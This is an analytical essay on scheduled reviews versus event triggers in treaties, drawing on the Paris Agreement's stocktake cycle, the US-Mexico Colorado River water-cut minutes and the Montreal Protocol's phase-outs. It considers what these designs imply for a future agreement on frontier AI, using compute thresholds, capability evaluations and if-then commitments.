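# Scheduled reviews and event triggers in international agreements, and which suits AI

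## What is the difference between a scheduled review and an event trigger?

International agreements often deal with problems that keep changing after governments sign, so negotiators need a way for the obligations to change too. Governments that have joined the *Paris Agreement*, the 2015 treaty under the 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), submit a new climate pledge every five years, whatever has happened in the meantime. *Minute No. 323*, a 2017 agreement of the United States and Mexico's International Boundary and Water Commission (IBWC), instead ties Mexico's share of the Colorado River to the level of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam. Mexico gets less water in any year when forecasters expect the lake to begin at or below 1,075 feet above sea level. The two governments negotiated that cut in 2017, so they don't have to negotiate it when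 the water drops.

The climate pledges follow a *scheduled review*, an assessment of an agreement, held on dates fixed in advance. The water cut comes from an *event trigger*, a provision that changes obligations, or starts a decision on changing them, when a stated event occurs.

A treaty *party* is a state, or sometimes a bloc such as the European Union, that has accepted the treaty's obligations. Large treaties usually have a *conference of the parties*, or COP, a regular meeting where all the parties take decisions together. A *ratchet* is a rule or expectation that each new round of obligations is at least as strict as the last. Under the Paris Agreement's ratchet, each new pledge "will represent a progression beyond" the party's current one. This wording is softer than it looks, because the agreement uses "shall" for submitting a pledge but only "will" for improving on it. A review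 does not need a ratchet, since parties can meet on schedule, look at the evidence and leave their obligations unchanged.

A trigger's *indicator* is the quantity or condition it depends on, and its *threshold* is the value at which the parties count the trigger as reached. On the Colorado River, the indicator is Lake Mead's forecast level for the coming 1 January, not its level on the day of the forecast, and the threshold is 1,075 feet.

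### The five parts of either design

With either method, negotiators have to settle what starts the process, who assesses the situation, who decides, what follows, and how the obligation can later be relaxed.

The Paris Agreement uses scheduled reviews. The Conference of the Parties (COP) held the first "global stocktake", a review of the parties' collective progress, in 2023, and the treaty schedules another every five years unless the COP decides otherwise. Any party can also request an extraordinary session, which is held if at least a third of the parties support the request within six months. This lets governments meet early, but it isn't an event trigger in the sense used here because the treaty doesn't specify any event that would justify a request.

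The two agreements differ in who does the assessment. The parties to Paris carry out the stocktake themselves, through the COP, and they assess "collective progress", so no single country is graded. Mexico and the United States rely on the US Bureau of Reclamation, a US agency that runs the big federal dams and publishes a reservoir forecast every month. Its August forecast determines the following year's deliveries, including any cut to Mexico's water. Under the IBWC agreement, the United States must also give Mexico current data on rainfall, streamflow, storage and water use, so that Mexico can follow conditions in the basin and prepare for a cut.

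Under the Paris Agreement, the stocktake is supposed to "inform" the next pledges, but each government decides how to update its own "in a nationally determined manner", and nobody else, including the COP, can write a pledge for it. On the Colorado, nobody decides anything new once the forecast is out. A *judged trigger* falls between these two, because it counts as reached only when a person or body decides that it has been. For example, an outbreak becomes an international health emergency when the head of the World Health Organization declares it one.

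The trigger on the Colorado leads to a *pre-agreed consequence*, a change in obligations that the parties wrote into the agreement so that they need no new negotiation. IBWC's *2024 Colorado River Water Delivery Reductions* (2023) gives an example. The August 2023 forecast put Lake Mead at 1,065.27 feet on 1 January 2024. Because that was below 1,075 feet, Mexico's allotment for 2024 fell by 50,000 acre-feet (62 million cubic metres), about 3% of the normal 1.5 million acre-feet. Mexico also had to leave another 30,000 acre-feet in the system as savings that it could recover later. An official could have calculated both amounts from the forecast and the agreement's text, which isn't possible for a Paris pledge.

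A *loosening trigger* is an event trigger that relaxes obligations. Under the Colorado agreement, Mexico can recover the water it has saved once the August forecast puts the lake at 1,110 feet or higher. The 50,000-acre-foot cut also lapses automatically in any year when the forecast is high enough. Paris allows a party to adjust its pledge at any time "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition", but has no matching clause for a party that wants to lower its pledge.

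### When the parties look, and what happens then

A scheduled review takes place on a set date, while an event trigger applies when a specified event occurs. Negotiators choose separately whether the parties will then make a new decision or apply a consequence they agreed in advance. All four combinations exist, so a scheduled review can have an automatic consequence and an event trigger can lead only to talks.

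| | A new decision follows | A pre-agreed consequence follows |
|---|---|---|
| **The parties look by date** | UNFCCC climate pledges: every five years, each government writes a new one | Some tuna-fishing agreements: on set dates, a formula chosen beforehand turns new data on the stock into the next catch limit |
| **The parties look by event** | International Health Regulations: the World Health Organization's head declares an emergency, then issues recommendations for it | IBWC water cuts: a forecast at or below 1,075 feet reduces Mexico's deliveries |

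The categories are a bit neater than the agreements. The Colorado commission belongs in the event row because the date alone changes nothing. It consults the forecast every August, so it arguably looks by date too, but after a wet winter Mexico still gets its full allotment. A tuna formula, by contrast, produces a catch limit every time officials run it.

The Colorado agreement also contains a trigger of the weaker kind. If the forecast falls to 1,045 feet, the commission has to meet "to discuss measures that could be undertaken", on the understanding that both countries may need deeper cuts. The same forecast also raises the recoverable savings that Mexico must leave in the system from 34,000 to 76,000 acre-feet. The parties fixed that increase in advance, so it needs no meeting.

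Their next agreement, Minute 334, relies more on consultation. It was signed on 2 September 2026 (Bureau of Reclamation, 2026) and runs to the end of 2028. According to WaterWorld's *U.S., Mexico agree to Colorado River operating measures through 2028* (2026), Mexico takes a flat cut of 250,000 acre-feet in both 2027 and 2028. Worse forecasts lead to consultations about further cuts in 2028, and a forecast of 1,125 feet or more leads to a discussion about extra water. Forecasts still trigger talks, but the parties will have to decide how to respond.

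### Why the consequence may matter as much as the timing

Scheduled reviews and event triggers can be compared by their *response lag*, the time between a change in the world and the resulting obligation taking effect. This lag includes the wait until somebody examines the change, the time spent deciding what to do, and the delay before the new obligation starts. An event trigger can shorten the wait but not the decision, which could easily take the longest in a treaty with many parties. If the parties agree on the consequence in advance, they don't have to decide on it after the event.

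Fixed dates can cause long delays even in an automatic system. The Colorado forecast appears in August and the cut starts on 1 January, more than four months later, even though nothing is negotiated in between. Only the August forecast counts, so a sharp drop in the reservoir in September would not affect Mexico's deliveries until the January after next, about sixteen months later. The wait can be even longer under the Paris Agreement. Unless governments choose to act early, they would not consider a discovery made just after the 2023 stocktake until the next one in 2028, and would only then start work on the pledges that respond to it.

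*Legislating for Good Times and Bad* (Kamin, 2017) gives the best account of what happens when decisions are left for later, though it covers US domestic law. It studies how Congress deals with "policy drift", where a law stays the same while the conditions that justified it change. For example, a 1983 deal was meant to keep Social Security, the public pension system, solvent for at least seventy-five years. By 2016 its trustees expected the money to run out in 2034, and Congress had not acted on the worse projections.

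Kamin distinguishes two remedies that lawmakers can write into a statute. An automatic-adjustment mechanism changes the policy by itself when circumstances change, as when a pension formula follows the system's projected balance. An alarm bell only prompts Congress to act. Kamin's prominent example of an alarm bell is an expiry date, so a date can set off an alarm just as an event can. Kamin favours wider use of automatic adjustment because it often responds more quickly and predictably than later decisions by Congress, agencies or courts.

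Congress is not a treaty body, so this is evidence by analogy, and if anything the analogy probably understates the problem. Kamin blames drift partly on a crowded agenda and partly on a system in which several actors can each block a law. In a conference of nearly two hundred governments working by consensus, at least as many participants can block a decision.

The drawback of an automatic rule is that it can use only the information its drafters built into it. In Kamin's example, a formula can raise or lower a carbon price as emissions or permit prices move, but it cannot take account of new research on how strongly temperatures respond to carbon emissions. Somebody has to read the research and make a judgement. A reservoir level is an unusually good indicator because it is so closely tied to what the parties care about, whether there will be enough water to deliver. With a poor indicator,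 the pre-agreed consequence still takes effect on time but imposes the wrong obligation.

Automatic rules are presumably also harder to agree on, since each party can calculate what it stands to lose. Mexico accepted the savings part of the 2017 deal only on condition that a matching American plan took effect.

A scheduled review takes place without anyone having to notice a change first. The Regulatory Review's *Pursuing Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (2021) describes the results of looking back at existing US regulations as "episodic and limited", despite long-standing calls for such reviews, and suggests that making them periodic could help. This evidence is also domestic, but the same problem applies to international agreements, because a review that anyone may hold at any time is easy to put off. Negotiators who prefer triggers can add a *backstop date*, a fixed date on which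 a review takes place even if no trigger has been reached. That way, a review still happens if they chose the wrong indicator and a problem arises that it doesn't measure.

### Why AI raises the question

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models it covers keep changing. The two indicators that come up most often for an agreement about them are training compute and capability evaluations. *Training compute* is the total amount of calculation used to make a model, usually counted in arithmetic operations. Developers can estimate it before training begins, but it measures an input and gives little direct information about the resulting model's abilities. A *capability evaluation* is a test of what a model can do.

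A primer from the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, explains such tests using the example of biological and chemical weapons. The ideal experiment would ask novices with basic equipment to make a weapon, and compare those who had an AI model with those who didn't. Nobody can run that experiment, but evaluators can run laboratory tasks with harmless substitutes. These are slow and expensive, so most of the tests in use when the primer appeared were much simpler, such as questions about biology and chemistry. Because these questions are deliberately easier than the real task, a model that does badly on them is unlikely to replace an expert adviser, but a good score doesn't establish whether it could.

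The same primer discusses *if-then commitments*, which are promises to have stated safeguards in place if an AI model has a stated capability. Such a commitment is an event trigger in which the capability is the indicator and the safeguards are the pre-agreed consequence. By 2024, AI companies differed on whether to specify the safeguards for each capability level in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic tied particular safeguards to particular levels. Google DeepMind listed the levels and a range of safeguards but would match them case by case, though it planned to change this in a later version.

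The pace of AI development makes this pressing. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. If governments had held a five-yearly AI review that month, the next would be due in November 2027, and every ability that chatbots and their successors have gained since then would have come between the two reviews. Even the four months between a Colorado forecast and a cut is long enough for a leading developer to release a new model.

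Changes in AI are likely to be both fast and hard to predict, according to the Carnegie Endowment primer. Their speed favors triggers with consequences agreed in advance, but their unpredictability makes those consequences hard to set. American and Mexican negotiators had decades of river records and joint computer models when they chose 1,075 feet, and they knew how losing an acre-foot of water would affect a farm. Negotiators writing an AI agreement would have to set the consequence of a capability that no model has yet shown, using tests that may not exist yet.

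## Has the Paris Agreement's five-year cycle tightened climate pledges?

The Paris Agreement is the biggest test so far of a scheduled review combined with a ratchet. Its parties have completed one full round, from the stocktake that ended in 2023 to the pledges for 2035 that followed, and it added very little to what governments had already promised. Pledges became much stronger between 2016 and 2021, but that was before the first stocktake.

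### How one turn of the cycle works

Climate pledges are formally called *nationally determined contributions*, or NDCs. Article 4 of the Paris Agreement requires each party to submit a pledge and pursue domestic measures "with the aim of achieving" it. A government therefore breaks the treaty if it submits nothing, but probably not if it submits a pledge, tries to meet it and fails. Each pledge should also reflect the party's "highest possible ambition", but each party judges this for itself. The treaty's secretariat records pledges in a public registry and cannot reject weak ones.

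Article 4 also does not define "progression". A country that had promised to cut its emissions by 40% between 2010 and 2030 could next promise 45% by 2035. The new target is stricter, so the country has progressed, even though its cuts would slow from two percentage points a year to one. The ratchet is meant to stop countries from weakening their targets, but it can still let them cut emissions more slowly.

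Between pledges, Article 13 requires governments to report their emissions and their progress. Outside experts review each report and point out where the country could improve, and then the other parties discuss it. By 1 June 2026, 133 parties had filed the current reports and experts had reviewed 82 of them, according to UNFCCC's *Progress made in implementing the outcomes of the global stocktake* (2026). Individual countries come under scrutiny only in this process, which the treaty's drafters kept gentle by requiring it to be "non-intrusive" and "non-punitive". They kept the compliance committee under Article 15 gentle too.

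The stocktake comes next, under Article 14. Governments and others submit information, experts and officials assess it, and the parties then negotiate the conclusions. They must consider equity and "the best available science", and they decide by consensus. They can only urge governments to do more, whereas the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, can tighten that treaty's limits. New pledges are due two years after the stocktake.

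### The first full round

The first stocktake ended at COP28 in Dubai in December 2023. The parties concluded that climate action had sped up since 2015, but that the world was not on track to limit warming to 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels, the more ambitious of the treaty's two temperature goals (the other is "well below" 2°C). They called for measures including tripling renewable energy capacity by 2030 and transitioning away from fossil fuels. They also agreed that each of them would explain how the stocktake had informed its next pledge.

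Those pledges were due in 2025, and most were late. *The Paris Agreement Turns 10* (Kustova, Dietz and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 25 parties had submitted one by the middle of that year. The European Union, China and India had yet to submit theirs. The total had reached 134 by the end of January 2026 and 143 by June, nearly three-quarters of the membership. Five of the world's thirty largest emitters, including India, had still filed nothing when 2026 began. Nobody can penalise a party for filing late or not at all, and Kustova and colleagues describe even procedural compliance as eroding.

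Of the 143 parties that had submitted pledges by June, 90% said that the stocktake had informed their pledge, and 83% explained how. These figures are weak evidence of the stocktake's influence, because the parties had agreed to make such statements and a government loses nothing by making one.

*GST in NDCs* (Beuermann, Brandemann and colleagues, 2026), a study for the German Environment Agency, compared the text of 75 pledges with 14 paragraphs of the Dubai decision that deal with cutting emissions. ("GST" is the global stocktake.) The pledges cover 101 countries plus the EU and about 81% of global emissions. The researchers used an AI tool, NotebookLM, to extract the relevant passages and checked its output by hand against the originals. They separated pledges that credited the stocktake when discussing a subject from pledges that covered the same subject without mentioning the stocktake.

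Sixty-nine of the 75 pledges mentioned the stocktake, and 53 drew on at least one of the 14 paragraphs. They cited some subjects much more often than others. Forty-five pledges cited the call for more renewable energy and better energy efficiency, and 28 pledges had a numerical target for it. Thirty-two cited the transition away from fossil fuels, though 14 pledges had only a general statement about it. Only 20 cited the phase-down of coal power, and 14 cited the phase-out of fossil fuel subsidies.

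Many pledges included items from the Dubai list without attributing them to the stocktake. For example, 66 pledges covered economy-wide targets, but only 31 credited the stocktake. It may have influenced the other governments without their saying so, or they may have planned these targets anyway. Beuermann and colleagues can't tell which from the documents, and they leave to future research whether the stocktake changed national ambition or merely supplied "a new vocabulary" for existing plans.

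In Dubai the parties asked each other to revisit their 2030 targets by the end of 2024, which would have meant tightening them ahead of schedule. Only seven pledges cited this request, making it the paragraph that governments cited least. That count slightly understates the response, because Beuermann and colleagues found that some countries had strengthened a 2030 target without mentioning the request, but governments still mostly waited for the next scheduled date.

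### Did the new pledges ask for more?

The International Energy Agency (IEA) has calculated how each round of pledges would affect carbon dioxide emissions from energy if governments met them.

| Pledges or period | Yearly change in energy-related CO₂ |
|---|---|
| Actual emissions since 2010 | about +1.1% |
| First pledges (2016) | +0.6% |
| Revised 2030 pledges, made around COP26 in Glasgow (2021) | about −1% |
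| New pledges, for 2024 to 2035 | +0.4%, or −0.3% if conditions are met |

The conditions in the last row mostly concern money and technical help, which many developing countries require before they carry out part of their pledge. Emissions in 2035 would be about 4% higher than in 2024 without that help and about 3% lower with it.

The second round of pledges was a large improvement on the first, but the third was weaker than the second. Part of the decline is due to the United States, which began to withdraw in January 2025 and left a year later, so the IEA leaves its pledges out of the new total. The total is also incomplete because the countries that had filed by late March 2026 account for close to 75% of energy-related emissions. But both gaps reflect weaknesses in the five-year cycle, since a party can escape it by leaving or filing late. The average also hides wide differences between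 the parties that stayed. Advanced economies' new pledges imply emissions cuts of 5.5% a year, while those of developing economies imply growth of 2.6% a year, barely below the 2.7% in their previous round.

Warming projections support much the same conclusion. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) puts warming in 2100 at 2.6°C if governments meet their 2030 and 2035 targets, the same as its previous estimate. Now that the 2035 round has closed, the group judges that governments "failed to meaningfully improve the outlook". When it includes long-term promises such as reaching net zero emissions by 2050, its estimate is 2.1°C, down from 2.2°C a year earlier. However, these promises are the easiest for today's governments to make because they fall due decades from now.

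The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) published its own yearly assessment in October 2026. Shah (2026) reports in *Five Facts You Need To Know From The U.N.'s Major Emissions Gap* that UNEP concluded the world can no longer avoid overshooting 1.5°C, although faster emissions cuts could still limit the peak and bring temperatures back down by the end of the century.

### How much credit does the cycle deserve?

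The agreement's defenders have a reasonable case. In 2015, common projections of warming under the policies of the time were well above 3°C by 2100, and Climate Action Tracker's current figure is 2.7°C. The agreement also had 195 parties before the American withdrawal. A United Nations legal introduction to the treaty attributes this wide participation to its mixed design, which leaves the content of pledges to each government. A treaty with tougher rules might have had far fewer members. *Paris Agreement Progress* (2025), from the American climate think tank C2ES, also lists institutional results, such as a working system of international carbon markets and adaptation plans from 62 developing countries.

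Defenders also argue that regular reviews put governments under public pressure. Kustova and colleagues accept that pressure from peers and the public has produced some gains, but found that it also leads some governments to inflate their pledges. They add that campaigners and COP presidencies put only limited pressure on governments that missed the 2025 deadline.

But clean energy became far cheaper over the same decade, and governments would have built more of it with or without a treaty. Clean electricity met all the growth in world demand in 2025, according to Climate Action Tracker. Solar prices were already dropping quickly before 2015, though the treaty may have helped to bring them down further, because targets create demand and manufacturers' costs fall as they produce more.

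The timing doesn't suggest that the stocktake tightened pledges. Climate Action Tracker's analysts think collective progress has stalled for five years, so most of the improvement since 2015 came before the first stocktake ended. The fixed date for new pledges is more likely to have helped, since governments made the large improvement around Glasgow, when their five-yearly revision was due (a year late, because of the pandemic). Even then, it is hard to know how much they would have promised if solar power had still been expensive.

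The content of the pledges also fits the cheap-energy explanation fairly well. Governments took up the call for renewables, where costs had fallen, much more readily than the calls to phase down coal or end subsidies, which would hurt somebody at home. This isn't conclusive, because the renewables paragraph also had clear numbers, which Beuermann and colleagues think make a request easier to adopt. They want more numbers in the next stocktake.

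Governments' pledges also go only slightly beyond their existing policies. Climate Action Tracker projects 2.7°C of warming under current policies and 2.6°C if governments meet their 2030 and 2035 targets. Some targets are weaker than current policies, and for those its analysts use the policy projection instead. If the five-year cycle were pushing governments to do more, one would expect a larger gap between their pledges and their policies. The deadline does seem to get most governments to submit a pledge, but how ambitious it is probably depends more on what the energy transition costs them at home.

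### Pledge and review in the laboratory

Nobody can observe what emissions would have been without the Paris Agreement. Barrett and Dannenberg's *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (2016) instead used a game that groups played with or without a review. The players were 195 students in Magdeburg, Germany, in groups of five.

Each player started with five black poker chips worth 10 cents each and fifteen red chips worth €1 each. These stood for cheap and expensive ways of cutting emissions, though the instructions never mentioned climate change. Every chip a player contributed paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, a "catastrophe" cost every player €20. Above 50, the chance of this fell steadily, reaching zero at 100. The group had only 25 black chips, so it could not lower the risk without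 contributing red ones.

The payoffs gave each player a reason to let others contribute. Above 50 chips, each extra chip lowered the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points. This was worth an average of 40 cents to each player, on top of the usual 5 cents. A red chip therefore cost its owner €1 and returned 45 cents, while the five players together gained €2.25. Including a starting fund of €19, each player would leave with €24 if everybody contributed everything and €14.50 if nobody contributed.

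The players first proposed a group target, and the median proposal was adopted. They then pledged individual amounts and contributed in two stages. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding. In three of the four versions, the players also graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), as in German schools. They did this after the pledges, between the two contribution stages, or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's payment.

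In every version of the game, average pledges fell short of the target and average contributions fell short of the pledges. Reviews affected proposed targets and pledges more than contributions. Players without a review proposed targets of about 79 chips on average, while those who expected to be graded after pledging or at the end proposed about 13 more. Pledges also rose, largely because the targets were higher.

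Contributions changed much less. Grading after the pledges or halfway through made no statistically significant difference. Groups graded at the end contributed 19% more than groups without a review, enough to lower the average chance of catastrophe from 84% to 62%. A reduction that large would be valuable, but the experiment had only 39 groups, and even if reviews had no effect, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in nine.

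Players who pledged little almost always gave little, but those who pledged a lot didn't always give a lot. A few free riders could drag down a group's total, partly because others gave less once they saw the early results. Only one player in all eleven groups that gave 75 chips or more had held back in the first stage, while the six worst groups averaged more than one and a half such players each.

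Players in the game graded individuals, which the stocktake never does, so the real review is probably weaker. But each group played for money only once, and a ratchet needs several rounds to work, so the game may understate the effect of the Paris cycle.

A later experiment, reported in *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim, 2025), included repeated pledges. In it, 371 participants in Singapore played 18 rounds in groups of three. Producing more earned a player more money but raised everyone's risk of a disaster that wiped out the earnings. After three opening rounds, some groups made new pledges every three rounds, voted on them and chose individually whether to join the agreement. In some versions players paid a fine for each unit above their pledge, and in some they awarded one another reputation points,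 with a tree planted in the winner's name.

Most participants joined and kept their pledges, but they had pledged so little that production didn't fall in any version, even those with fines. Players in Magdeburg typically broke generous promises, whereas the usual problem in Singapore was that the promises were too easy to keep. Stricter enforcement would help only with broken promises, because a fine for missing your own target doesn't raise a target that is too low. The 2035 round looks more like Singapore, at least on Climate Action Tracker's figures.

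Barrett and Dannenberg found no sign that pledge and review does harm, and they recommend adding other kinds of agreements rather than scrapping it. Their example was the effort then under way to bring HFCs, a group of powerful greenhouse gases used in cooling, under the Montreal Protocol.

### COP31 and the second stocktake

The second stocktake has begun on schedule. Its information phase was due to open at COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, and countries there launched a new check on whether governments are keeping their climate promises on 18 November 2026, according to allAfrica's *COP31 Deadlock Persists As Countries Launch New 'Climate Reality Check'* (2026). The technical assessment will run from June 2027 to June 2028, and the political phase ends at COP33 in November 2028. The next pledges are due around 2030, when some of the evidence will be several years old.

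Almost everything else at COP31 went badly. The talks ran two days over and ended, for the first time since 2009, without a *cover decision*, the overall political agreement that usually closes COP. The European Parliament's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) blames a group of oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia, together with Russia, for blocking any mention of fossil fuels. It says more than 130 parties then refused a text that didn't mention them. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), written for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, blames the EU for insisting on fossil fuel language that others couldn't accept. It disputes the figure of 130 and counts more than 100 developing countries that didn't support the EU's demand. Both accounts come from interested parties, but they agree that the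 conference works by consensus, which allowed either camp to stop the other.

The parties also could not agree on guidance about the "features" of pledges, meaning the characteristics that every pledge should have. This failure got less attention, but it matters most for the cycle. Governments choose different baselines, target years and methods, so it is hard to tell whether two similar countries are making similar efforts, and peer pressure depends on that comparison. Under the UNFCCC's draft rules, the item moves automatically to the next session, as do the programme for raising ambition on emission cuts and the item on how the parties should take decisions.

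Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) notes that many items did pass in the closing session, including limited steps on support for countries hit by climate disasters. The collapse also didn't cancel the stocktake or the next pledges, because their timetable doesn't depend on a new agreement at each COP. This is a strength of fixed dates, because even if the parties agree on almost nothing in 2026, they still have to return to the question in 2028.

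They may come back to it without the main scientific evidence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, is preparing three large reports, on the physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on ways to cut emissions. Its member governments have to agree on the publication dates, and in each of the six previous cycles they did so within two years. The current cycle began in July 2023, and they were still arguing in mid-November 2026 (Heilprin, 2026, *Climate talks hit science impasse as Guterres warns of catastrophe*).

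According to Carbon Brief's *Why the standoff between nations over the next IPCC reports matters*, dozens of countries want all three reports in 2028, in time for the stocktake. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been the most vocal in favour of finishing the reports on impacts and on emission cuts after the stocktake. Climate Analytics (2025), a climate research institute, also lists China and South Africa among the opponents of the faster timetable. The opponents argue that researchers and officials in poorer countries need more time to publish, review and approve the material. Kari de Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, told Carbon Brief that there is clearly obstruction but that some concerns about inclusion are legitimate.

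The timing matters because of the role IPCC authors played in the first stocktake. Bill Hare, who heads Climate Analytics, recalls that they took part in its workshops and could contradict governments that played down the gap between their pledges and 1.5°C. Even the faster timetable would now be tight. Under the version the IPCC's co-chairs proposed in October 2025, governments would approve the last two reports in July and September 2028, after the technical assessment has finished.

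A country that can't postpone a review can therefore still hold back information the review needs. If the slower timetable prevails, governments will hold the stocktake in 2028 anyway and rely on other sources, such as UNEP's yearly reports and IEA data. Hare worries that they will also use less reliable "so-called science".

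## Why did scheduled reviews tighten the Montreal Protocol?

The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer also runs on fixed dates and expert reports. In 1987 its parties agreed to halve their production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Five years later they agreed to stop almost completely by 1996. The Paris Agreement has a similar timetable, but its first stocktake produced nothing comparable. The Montreal parties' power to turn an expert finding into a binding limit and the fairly low cost of replacing CFCs explain the tightening better than the timetable does.

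### From a panel's finding to a binding limit

Article 6 requires the parties to assess their controls "beginning in 1990, and at least every four years thereafter" (UNEP, *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*). At least a year before each assessment, they must convene panels of experts, who then have a year to report.

Three panels now do this work, covering the science of the ozone layer, the effects of its loss (such as skin cancer and crop damage), and technology and economics. Members of the third panel work out which uses industry could give up for each chemical, how soon and at what cost. The experts on the panels approve their own reports, whereas governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which gives a reluctant country more chances to cause delays.

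In 1989, the science panel reported the finding that did most to change the treaty. Negotiators had agreed to a 50% cut in 1987, while scientists were still arguing about what caused the ozone hole over Antarctica. The panel could now attribute the hole to chlorine and bromine from industrial chemicals. It also expected chlorine in the air to at least double over the next century, from about three parts per billion, even if every country in the world complied with the 1987 limits.

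A 50% cut in CFC emissions would slow the build-up without coming close to reversing it, because CFCs stay in the air for so long. If emissions hold steady, the amount of a gas in the atmosphere eventually settles at its yearly emissions multiplied by its lifetime. CFC-12, one of the main CFCs, lasts about a century. If countries halved their emissions, it would build up to roughly fifty years' worth of emissions at the old rate, and in 1989 the air held only about twenty years' worth. The panel concluded that governments would have to eliminate emissions of CFCs and several related chemicals to close the ozone hole.

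That showed governments what protecting the ozone layer would require, but not whether industry could do it. In the same year, a technology panel reported that industry could replace more than 95% of its CFC use by 2000.

The parties met in London in June 1990 and agreed to end CFC production and use by 2000. They did this through *adjustment*, a power in Article 2 to tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, based on the panels' assessments. Governments don't have to ratify an adjustment. The parties must first try to reach consensus, but if that fails, a two-thirds majority can bind everyone, including those who voted against. They have always reached consensus, though a country that expects to lose a vote has good reason to settle.

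An adjustment normally takes effect six months after the UN notifies the parties, and the London schedule became binding in March 1991, less than nine months after the meeting. The parties also agreed in London to add new chemicals to the treaty, which required an *amendment*. Governments had to ratify the amendment, so it took effect only in August 1992, and only for countries that had ratified it.

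### How 50% became 100%

The limits below applied to developed countries and are relative to 1986 levels. They cover both production and "consumption", which the treaty defines as production plus imports minus exports.

| Meeting | CFC limits | What the panels had reported |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, September 1987 | Freeze from mid-1989, 20% cut from mid-1993, 50% from mid-1998 | Nothing yet |
| London, June 1990 | 50% cut from 1995, 85% from 1997, 100% from 2000 | 1989: chlorine would at least double under the 1987 limits; industry could replace over 95% of CFC use by 2000 |
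| Copenhagen, November 1992 | 75% cut from 1994, 100% from 1996, except for a few essential uses such as asthma inhalers | 1991: ozone was thinning outside the polar regions in spring and summer too; rich countries could stop nearly all use between 1995 and 1997 |

Developing countries had longer. They had to stop by 2010.

The Copenhagen meeting came early, since Article 6 didn't require another assessment until 1994. In London the parties had written into the schedule that they would review it in 1992 with a view to speeding it up, and the panels reported in late 1991, in time for that review. The new science made the problem more urgent for voters in rich countries, because the ozone layer was thinning where they lived and in the months when they spent more time outdoors.

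The panels were only part of the reason the controls tightened. In March 1988, more than a year before the first assessment, DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, announced that it would stop making them. In May 1989, governments meeting in Helsinki made a non-binding declaration that they would phase out CFCs by 2000, the same end date that the parties adopted in London a year later. The United States had also said before the Copenhagen meeting that it would phase them out by the end of 1995.

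Before each meeting, it was fairly clear that governments were moving toward tighter controls. The reviews gave them a common set of facts and a deadline for turning their declarations into law. Because the technology panel reported what engineers thought possible, a government that wanted a later phase-out date had to explain why its own industry couldn't do it.

### The ozone layer now

The parties have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat. The 2022 scientific assessment expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives these dates and adds that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since their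 peak around 2000, measured against levels before the hole. (WMO is the World Meteorological Organization, a UN agency.)

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to how strict the limits should be, because it varies with the weather. NOAA (2026), the US ocean and atmosphere agency, reported with NASA that the 2025 hole was small but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA's scientists attributed the 2026 hole's size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind around Antarctica that traps cold air. They still expect the ozone layer to recover later this century, and estimate that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 levels. If the parties had tied their limits to the size of each year's hole, the limits would have loosened in 2025 and tightened in 2026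 because of the weather.

Experts reviewing the evidence every four years can distinguish a long-term trend from the effects of weather, but they need time. NOAA's timetable for the 2026 assessment runs from a discussion paper in 2024 to delivery on 31 December 2026. The assessment could cite only studies that a journal had accepted by 1 June, so a finding published that autumn would normally have to wait for the next assessment, around 2030. In the meantime, the science panel's co-chairs can bring urgent findings to the parties' yearly meetings, according to WMO's *Ozone Assessment Panel Meeting* (2026).

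### Was it the timetable?

The Paris Agreement has a review every five years and the Montreal Protocol has one at least every four, a difference too small to explain such different results. Some of the strongest evidence against the timetable as the explanation comes from the Montreal Protocol itself, where the parties have restricted some chemicals much more slowly than others under the same reviews and voting rules.

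Methyl bromide, a pesticide that also destroys ozone, is an example. Developed countries were supposed to stop using it in 2005, but the treaty allows exemptions for uses that the parties agree are critical. American growers of crops such as strawberries and tomatoes said the alternatives didn't work well enough, and in 2005 the United States obtained exemptions for more than a third of the amount it had used in 1991. The technology panel reviewed such requests every year, but frequent reviews couldn't provide a substitute that the growers would accept.

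The treaty also leaves out *feedstocks*, chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape into the air. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) found that continuing emissions are slowing the recovery, by about seven years according to Scientific Frontline's *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer* (2026). The parties had the subject on their agenda in November 2025 but postponed a decision, according to IISD's *Summary of the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025).

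The parties to the Montreal Protocol had several advantages that governments lack under the Paris Agreement, but not all of them explain the tightening. One was the protocol's trade measures, which banned imports of CFCs from countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out would lose customers. That gave countries a strong reason to join, but Paris attracted nearly every country without such a ban and still got weak pledges.

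Money mattered more, mainly for developing countries. In London the parties created the Multilateral Fund, which pays for those countries' extra costs, and China and India joined the treaty within the next two years. Without them, their growing demand for refrigerators could have cancelled out much of the rich countries' cuts. The fund has stayed small. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, nearly half of it left over from earlier years. In 2024, governments set a climate finance goal of $300 billion a year by 2035, which is more than a thousand times as much per year, and many developing countries called it far too little.

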